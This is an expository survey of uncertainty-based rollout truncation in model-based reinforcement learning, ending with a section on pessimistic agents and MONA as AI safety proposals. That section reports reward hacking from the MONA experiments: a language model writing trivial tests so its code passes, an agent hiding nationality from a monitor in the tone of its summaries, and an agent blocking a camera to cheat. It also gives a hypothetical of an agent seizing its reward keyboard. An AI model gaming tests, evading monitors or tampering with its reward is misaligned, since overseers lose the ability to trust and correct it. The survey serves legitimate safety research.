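Model-based value expansion uses the model to help compute the targets that train the value function. The model predicts H steps from a real state, and the target is the sum of the predicted rewards plus a learned value for the last state. The designer normally picks one H for the whole task. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead let the agent learn how many steps to predict from each state.

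They start from a bound. Let V̂ be the H-step target computed with the model, and V the same target computed with the real environment. Then

| V̂(s) − V(s) | ≤ K × [ γw₀ + γ²w₁ + … + γᴴwₕ₋₁ ]

Here wₜ is the model's expected one-step error in the state the agent actually reaches after t steps. In an environment without randomness, this error is the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. K limits how fast the targets can change between states.

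The sum in brackets has the form of a return, with errors in place of rewards, so the agent can learn it in the same way as it learns values. If E(s, h) is the error that builds up over h steps from state s, then

E(s, h) = w(s) + γ × average E(s′, h − 1), with E(s, 0) = 0

For every transition in its replay buffer, the agent can compare the model's prediction with what happened, so it can learn E by bootstrapping without collecting extra data.

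The agent can't set a hard limit on E because it doesn't know K. Xiao and colleagues' method, AdaMVE, instead averages the targets for all horizons from 0 up to a maximum, giving horizon h a weight proportional to exp(−E(s, h)/τ). The setting τ controls how quickly the weights fall as E grows. Suppose the maximum is 5, τ is 1 and there is no discounting. Where the model is perfect, all six horizons get equal weight and the average horizon is 2.5 steps. If the first three steps are accurate and each later step has an error of 2, the average drops to 1.6. If every step has an error of 2, it drops to 0.16, so the agent learns almost as if it had no model.

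Xiao and colleagues tested AdaMVE in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was exact in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. With a fixed horizon, learning diverged. AdaMVE shortened its horizon to almost zero in the fourth room, kept it long elsewhere, and learned faster than a standard model-free method. It also did better than a fixed horizon when a model trained in an open space was used in a maze with walls.

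The results were weaker when the agent had to learn its model during the task. AdaMVE then did no better than the methods it was meant to improve on, and the best fixed horizon was a single step in every task. Xiao and colleagues say this is because it is hard to track the errors of a model that keeps changing. They got better results by training the model on only the half of each batch with the lowest accumulated error, which should make it reliable for some inputs rather than mediocre for all of them.

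AdaMVE compares predictions with real outcomes, so it can detect errors that all the networks in an ensemble share, but only where it has real transitions. An offline agent that tries new behaviour in its model has no real transitions for that behaviour, so it would have to extrapolate E from the recorded data.

### Stopping when uncertainty adds up

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a rule for the offline setting called TATU. It adds up the uncertainty u along a rollout and stops before the total passes

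ε = (largest u in the recorded data) / α

where α is a setting, usually 2. If the largest recorded u is 1, the limit is 0.5. A rollout whose steps each have a u of 0.12 can then last four steps, because a fifth would bring the total to 0.6. MOReL checks each step separately, so with its threshold at the largest recorded value it would never stop this rollout.

The telescoping lemma behind MOPO gives a reason to add up the uncertainties across steps. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, a model overestimates a policy's return by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the discounted sum of its one-step errors. When that sum stays below ε and rewards after the cut are not counted, the overestimate is at most 99ε for γ = 0.99. With only a separate limit on each step, many small errors can still add up to a large overestimate.

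Zhang and colleagues state a much tighter bound. Leaving aside errors about where episodes start, they say the overestimate is at most ε times the largest possible size of a penalized reward. This can't be right in general, because one wrong transition can change every later reward. In the earlier example of Hopper's lunge, the accumulated error was no more than 0.4, but the model overestimated the return by about 28.7. With no penalties and rewards of at most 1, the published bound would be at most 0.4.

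TATU penalizes uncertainty as well as ending predictions early. It subtracts λu from every predicted reward, with λ = 1, and a further fixed amount at the step where it ends the prediction. Zhang and colleagues added it to MOPO and COMBO and tested them on the 12 D4RL robot datasets. MOPO's average score rose from 49.4 to 71.3 and COMBO's from 66.8 to 72.0. MOPO improved most on Hopper, where its score on the medium-replay data rose from 32.7 to 104.4. On HalfCheetah's medium data, MOPO's score fell from 73.1 to 61.9.

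TATU's improvement over MOPO may come mostly from a weak MOPO baseline. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports a score of 70.3 for a tuned version of MOPO on the same datasets, about one point below MOPO with TATU.

TATU also caps its rollouts at five steps. On Hopper's medium-replay data, Zhang and colleagues tried other caps with MOPO:

| Longest rollout allowed | Score |
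|---|---|
| 1 step | 26.7 |
| 3 steps | 100.4 |
| 5 steps | 104.4 |
| 7 steps | 102.0 |
| 10 steps | 103.7 |

The cap made little difference beyond three steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one-step rollouts fail because they add too little variety to the training data. The edge-of-reach problem is another possible cause.

The best value of α depended on the learning method. With MOPO, scores stayed above 96 for values from 1 to 4 and fell to 52.8 at 5, where the limit excluded most predicted steps. TD3+BC, which partly imitates its training data, needed a stricter limit. Its score rose from 32.1 at α = 1 to 61.9 at α = 4.

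### Planning for the average model

Most earlier methods of this kind used uncertainty to keep rollouts short. TATU limited them to five steps, the online method M2AC to 10, and the offline planner MOPP to 16. Tianwei Ni and colleagues introduced NEUBAY in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. It has no uncertainty penalty and lets a rollout continue for as long as the model seems reliable, up to the full length of the task.

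NEUBAY stands for "neutral Bayesian". It treats each of the 100 networks in its ensemble as one way the world might be, and searches for the policy with the highest average return across them, rather than planning for the worst plausible model.

To do well across many possible worlds, an agent has to find out which one it is in. NEUBAY's policy therefore has a memory of everything since the start of the episode. During training, NEUBAY picks one of the 100 models at random for each rollout and uses it throughout. MBPO picks a network at every step, which would make such a memory much less useful, because the agent could infer little about the network that predicts the next step from what it had learned about another.

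Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability. The first arm gives the reward half the time. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of the first arm and none of the second, so the networks agree on the first arm, while their disagreement on the second is about ten times larger.

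An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls the first arm and averages 0.5 per pull, however good the second arm is. NEUBAY's agent trains on some models in which the second arm is worse and others in which it is better. When deployed, it tries the second arm for a while and then settles on whichever arm seems better.

Suppose the agent without a penalty spends 10 of its 100 pulls trying the second arm. If that arm gives a reward only 1% of the time, the agent collects about 5 less total reward than the pessimistic agent. If the arm gives a reward 99% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent collects 49 more. In the tests, the agent without a penalty did slightly worse when the second arm was bad and clearly better when it was good.

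The pessimistic agent never corrects its mistake here because it never collects the information it would need. But experiments are unusually low-risk in the bandit, since a bad pull loses at most one reward and the agent can switch back immediately, whereas Hopper can't undo a fall. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest putting the uncertainty penalty back.

### Why the rollouts have to be long

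Without a penalty, the agent needs some other protection against inflated value estimates. Ni and colleagues get it from the length of the rollouts. The training target for an H-step rollout is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂ₕ₋₁ + γᴴQ̂ₕ

where Q̂ₕ is the learned value at the end of the rollout. If that value is wrong by ε, the error in the estimate at the start is at most

δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹δₕ₋₁ + γᴴε

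where δₜ is the error that training leaves in the update at step t. Extending the rollout shrinks the last term. With γ = 0.99 and a final value that is 30 too high, the effect on the starting estimate is:

| Rollout length | Share of the final error that remains | Overestimate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 95% | 28.5 |
| 64 steps | 53% | 15.8 |
| 256 steps | 8% | 2.3 |
| 512 steps | 0.6% | 0.2 |

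This bound measures the error relative to the policy's value in the learned model, so it leaves out model error. Long rollouts make the agent rely more on its model and less on its value function, which helps only if the model's predicted rewards are more accurate than the value estimates they replace.

To keep the predictions accurate enough, NEUBAY ends a rollout at the first step where the model's uncertainty, u, exceeds a chosen quantile of the u values in the recorded data. It measures u as the standard deviation of the 100 networks' predictions. At a quantile of 1.0, the threshold is the largest u in the data, as in MOReL's best setting on Hopper.

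When NEUBAY ends a prediction, it uses its ordinary value estimate for the last state, whereas MOReL gives its HALT state a fixed low value. Ending the prediction in NEUBAY therefore adds no penalty or bonus for reaching the uncertain region.

Small changes in the quantile have a large effect on rollout length. At 0.9, one recorded step in ten is above the threshold. If the model were as uncertain during a rollout as it is on the recorded data, and the steps were independent, a rollout would last about 10 steps on average at 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and 1,000 at 0.999. Real rollouts leave the data and stop sooner. At 0.9, most lasted between 1 and 10 steps.

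At 1.0, the rollouts were far longer. In 21 of the 23 tasks that allow 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest lasted 256 to 1,000.

Layer normalization makes predictions of such length possible by limiting how far the predicted state can move in one step. The prediction can then drift only in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially. Ni and colleagues compared networks with and without layer normalization in 18 combinations of training and test data. The worst errors exploded in 16 of the combinations without it and in none with it.

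NEUBAY's threshold can work with a less accurate uncertainty estimate than a penalty requires. In 5 of the 18 combinations, the rank correlation between the estimate u and the actual error was below 0.6. A penalty would often penalize the wrong steps in those cases, but a threshold only has to separate the severe errors from the rest. If all 100 networks share an error, neither method will detect it, and training on the other 99 models won't prepare the agent for it.

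### Changing the penalty and the threshold

Ni and colleagues then varied both responses in NEUBAY. They added an uncertainty penalty, and separately lowered the quantile so that rollouts ended sooner. They divided u by its average over the dataset, which makes a given λ roughly comparable across tasks.

The table shows average scores, leaving out the Adroit and AntMaze tasks on which NEUBAY scored close to zero. It includes NeoRL, another benchmark with Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. NeoRL's data come from more predictable policies and so cover fewer situations.

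| Setting | D4RL robots (12 datasets) | NeoRL robots (9) | Adroit (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, quantile 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| λ = 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| λ = 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| λ = 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| Quantile 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| Quantile 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Quantile 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

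On the D4RL robots, a small penalty barely changed the average score and a large one did moderate harm, while short rollouts ruined most policies by inflating their value estimates. On AntMaze, by contrast, even the smallest penalty in the full experiment, 0.04, cut the average to 5.0, while shorter rollouts did much less damage. On the smallest maze, the strictest threshold raised the score from 66.1 to 86.0.

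An agent can do well with short rollouts if something else, such as a penalty, holds its value estimates down. MOBILE combines short rollouts with a penalty, as MOPO does, and averages 80.0 on the same D4RL datasets, about the same as NEUBAY. The runs above each changed only one setting, and none combined short rollouts with a penalty, so they don't show that short rollouts are bad in general.

A penalty can also make longer rollouts safer. Ni and colleagues point to ADM-v2, which predicts whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt when it was weak. With little or no penalty, there is more reason to end rollouts where the model becomes unreliable.

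Ni and colleagues also replaced the uncertainty threshold with fixed rollout lengths. On the D4RL robots, the average scores were 14.8 with 3 steps, 24.8 with 10 and 70.6 with 256, compared with 80.1 with the threshold. On NeoRL, a fixed length of 256 steps averaged 62.8, compared with 64.7 for NEUBAY. Most of the improvement over short rollouts therefore came from length alone, and stopping at uncertain steps added 9.5 points on D4RL but only 1.9 on NeoRL. The comparison may slightly favour the threshold, since Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it.

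Memory mattered less on the robots than the bandit example might suggest. Without memory, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. In AntMaze, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. Ni and colleagues suggest that an agent controlling a walking robot can often learn enough about which model it is in from a single observation, but that an agent in a maze has to gather information about the maze over time.

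Ensemble size had a clearer effect. With 20 networks instead of 100, the D4RL average was 71.6, and with five it was 65.9.

### Where pessimism still does better

The average with a small penalty was 80.4, but individual scores changed greatly in both directions. A weight of 0.2 nearly doubled the score on Hopper's medium data but lowered the score on Walker2d's medium data from 106.4 to 77.9. On Hopper's random data, the best weight was 0.04, which raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2. The score on a robot-hand task with a small set of human demonstrations was highest at λ = 1, rising from 20.8 to 35.9.

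Choosing the best of the five weights for each D4RL dataset would give an average of 86.8, compared with 80.1 without a penalty. This figure is optimistic because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky runs. It still suggests that long rollouts and a penalty can work well together if the designer can find the right weight. The threshold was easier to set, since a quantile of 1.0 was best or nearly best on most datasets.

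NEUBAY also falls short of the best pessimistic methods on average:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

The averages for Adroit and AntMaze are lower here than in the previous table because they include the tasks on which NEUBAY failed.

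NEUBAY's performance depends on the data. Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how many situations the data cover. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

This is roughly what the bandit example predicts. If the recorded behaviour is poor, a policy that stays close to it will be poor too, so the agent has much to gain from trying something else. If the behaviour is decent but the data cover little, staying close is a reasonable choice, and the model has less data to support predictions about anything else. But a penalty does not always help with narrow data. Adding one to NEUBAY made it perform worse in AntMaze, where most of the datasets are narrow, and left it below the best methods on HalfCheetah's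 medium data.

NEUBAY removes the need to choose λ, but it still requires tuning. Ni and colleagues chose the learning rate of the policy's memory and the share of real data in training separately for each dataset, by testing the finished policies in the real environment. Many competing methods are tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a designer who has only the recorded data could not choose the settings like this.

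### Truncation while training the model

Uncertainty can also be used to limit how far ahead a model predicts while it is still learning. Li and colleagues trained their robot model on its own predictions over a fixed number of steps. Early in training, these predictions are poor, so the model learns little from the later steps and computation is wasted. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, rebuilt the model and ended each training rollout once the model's five output networks disagreed too much.

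They first trained the model on single steps and then briefly on 32-step rollouts. At the end of this warm-up, they measured the typical disagreement between the networks' predictions two steps ahead and used it as the threshold for the rest of training. Each rollout lasted between 4 and 32 steps. As the networks improved, their predictions differed less and the rollouts grew longer.

The table compares this with other ways of training on about 6 million recorded steps from a simulated ANYmal D. Errors are in standardized units, where always predicting the average state gives an error of about 1. Training compute is the number of prediction steps used in training. For the adaptive method, it is the number needed to match the accuracy of fixed 32-step training.

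| Training method | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Fixed 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Rebuilt version of Li and colleagues' method | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Length set by uncertainty | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Fixed 8-step training gave the best predictions over 32 steps but the worst over 160. The adaptive method had the lowest error over 160 steps and needed 72% fewer prediction steps than fixed 32-step training.

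More accurate long predictions did not clearly lead to better policies. Zymla and colleagues used their model to train policies with MOPO-PPO and an uncertainty penalty, then tested them in a simulator. They found no clear difference between the adaptive model and one trained with a fixed length. With both models, the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in the simulator shrank as the penalty weight λ increased.

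The researchers also recorded how the rollout length changed during adaptive training, then trained new models on the same schedule without using uncertainty. These models were just as accurate as the adaptively trained ones, so the benefit came from the sequence of rollout lengths. Using uncertainty helped because it produced a good sequence without anyone designing one.

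## Pessimistic and short-sighted agents in AI safety proposals

Some researchers have proposed pessimism and short horizons as ways to make very capable AI systems safer. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps a long planning horizon but judges each plan by the worst of its plausible world models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train agents that optimize one step at a time, while an overseer judges the later effects of each action. (MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.)

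### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a set of world models and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the full history, so it can describe an environment that changes over time or never returns to the same state. Before each action, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a setting β, such as 0.95, then plans for the worst of the selected models.

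In the 20-step task, plan A loses 100 at the end and plan B loses nothing. Suppose the agent has three models:

| Model | Probability | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss from either plan | 0.90 | 20 | 10 |
| A loses 100 | 0.06 | −80 | 10 |
| B loses 100 | 0.04 | 20 | −90 |

An agent that averages over the models expects 14 from A and 6 from B, so it chooses A. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the top two models. The worst returns in those models are −80 for A and 10 for B, so it correctly chooses B. With β = 0.99, it considers all three models. B's worst return is then −90, so it prefers A.

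The agent can also hand the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step it samples one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. With β = 0.99, the agent will usually sample the model in which neither plan loses. A mentor who follows B earns 10 there, far more than −80, so the agent may well defer and avoid A.

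The mentor also gives the agent new data. A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything unfamiliar, but it can learn from what happens when the mentor does.

### What the theorems guarantee

The performance theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's world models and the mentor's actual policy is among its mentor models. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the real ones never fall below some fixed positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1,

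lim inf (as t → ∞) of [ V(agent's pessimistic policy) − V(mentor's policy) ] ≥ 0

where both values refer to the real environment and start from the agent's situation at time t. In the long run, then, the pessimistic policy does at least about as well as the mentor's. The probability of deferring to the mentor also tends to zero.

Neither result shows how long this takes. The comparison also doesn't count any irreversible mistake the agent has already made, because both policies start from the same situation. Cohen and Hutter note that in environments this general, no one can bound the total reward an agent loses while learning, because it may fall into a trap it can't escape.

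The safety theorem is about unprecedented events. It assumes that the set of models contains every world model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and that the true environment, μ, is one of them. Checking whether an event E is happening at step t must take at most 1/t of the time limit and stay within the memory limit. (If models may use any polynomial amount of time, E can be anything that a program can check in polynomial time.) Then, with probability at least

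1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

the following holds at every step of the agent's life: if E has not happened before, it does not happen now, unless the mentor chose the action.

Here w(μ_E) is the prior probability of a model that matches the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Because μ_E and the true model make identical predictions until E happens, no earlier observation can change their relative probability. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E remains among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

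The theorem applies even if the designer hasn't defined the catastrophe or thought of it. But β may have to be extremely high. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. A period of mentor control before the agent starts acting can lower the required β by raising the probability of the true model, and with it that of μ_E.

The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster will also avoid causing equally simple new events that would be useful. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

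Cohen and Hutter also suggest, informally and without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism could discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's rewards, and two models fit the data. In the first, reward depends on how satisfied the people are. In the second, it depends only on which keys someone presses. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both would expect little reward from doing so, because the people would not be satisfied and the first model would therefore predict a low reward.

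### Optimizing one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it, and it is multi-step if it needs at least two of the agent's steps. An agent with perfect predictions can still do this, because the fault is in the reward. Like MONA, Jiang and colleagues' method shortens the planning horizon, but its purpose is to deal with possible errors in the model.

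At each step, a MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. This is the same as using a discount factor of zero with approval added to the reward. The approval does the work of a terminal value, except that it comes from the overseer's judgement and not from observed results.

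If the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best possible policy, the MONA agent is optimal. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad action look good.

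### MONA's experiments

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

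After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement.

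The second task was to approve or reject loan applications. The model summarized an application, then made a decision using only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. In the invented dataset, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

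Over five runs of each method, MONA scored about 0.4 and ordinary training scored higher. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants, whom it should reject, more negatively than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance dropped sharply, while MONA's did not. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. The penalty for mentioning nationality therefore can't have been why the agent hid it, and the researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

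The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box in the hole. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, with varying amounts of random noise.

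With accurate approval, the agent that optimized one step did what the designers wanted, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to cheat. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. In a separate test, MONA also retrained an agent that started out always cheating, so it does more than keep agents from discovering how to cheat.

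### When the judge of the far future is wrong

Cohen and Hutter's agent evaluates a plan's long-term effects using whichever plausible model predicts the worst outcome, while MONA relies on the overseer's judgment. The pessimistic agent can reject a plan because of a loss that no person has foreseen, as long as one of the models it considers predicts the loss. A MONA agent may have no world model at all, and its training discourages a plan only if the overseer expects the plan to go badly.

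The theorems all assume that the true environment is among the pessimistic agent's models. If it is missing, the models might all wrongly predict that A is safe, and planning for the worst of them would not help. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption almost harmless by including every computable world model, but no real computer could run the resulting agent. A practical version would need a much smaller set, such as an ensemble of neural networks, which could all make the same error. If one model wrongly predicts a bad outcome, the agent may defer unnecessarily or reject a useful precaution.

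A MONA overseer who fails to foresee a harm may reward the action that causes it. Critics have asked whether the agent will learn to impress its overseer without doing anything useful. MONA's developers reply that a fairly weak agent is unlikely to manage this, and that an overseer who approves a wrong click on a website can approve going back at the next step. This is a good answer when mistakes are easy to undo, but in the 20-step task the first action commits the agent to plan A, so disapproval at the second step comes too late.

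The overseer's approval has to depend on whether an action seems good in advance, rather than on how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes in the loan task. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on the reward for the copy's decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the copy to the rewarded decision. A more powerful forecaster can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without telling the overseer why.

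*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces the grid experiment and extends it to learned approval, to study how much approval can depend on results before MONA stops preventing reward hacking.

MONA also has no general safety guarantee. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that lists the expected answer to each test. An agent might also unintentionally take the first step of a longer hack because that step looks good in itself. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that a system trained on short-term rewards may still learn to pursue long-term goals of its own. MONA removes the training incentive for long-term plans but can't ensure that the system never makes them.

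### What each design costs

A MONA agent gives up good strategies that its overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. A pessimistic agent could in principle play such a move if every model it considered had the rules of Go right and predicted a win.

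Outside games, the pessimistic agent's plausible models will disagree more often. The closer β is to 1, the more low-probability models the agent has to consider and the more it may depend on its mentor. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that even a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain. They have no general proof that it would, and the β needed to rule out a catastrophe may be far higher than 99%.

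*MONA* (2025) recommended relying on better monitoring for the systems of the time and saving its method for more capable ones, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Work on pessimism has moved from planning to imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers agents that earn reward but pay a penalty for departing from a learned imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary imitation rules out only actions the person would definitely never take. The paper recommends a pessimistic imitation, which also rules out actions the person *might* never take and asks for help when it is too uncertain to act. The paper acknowledges that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.
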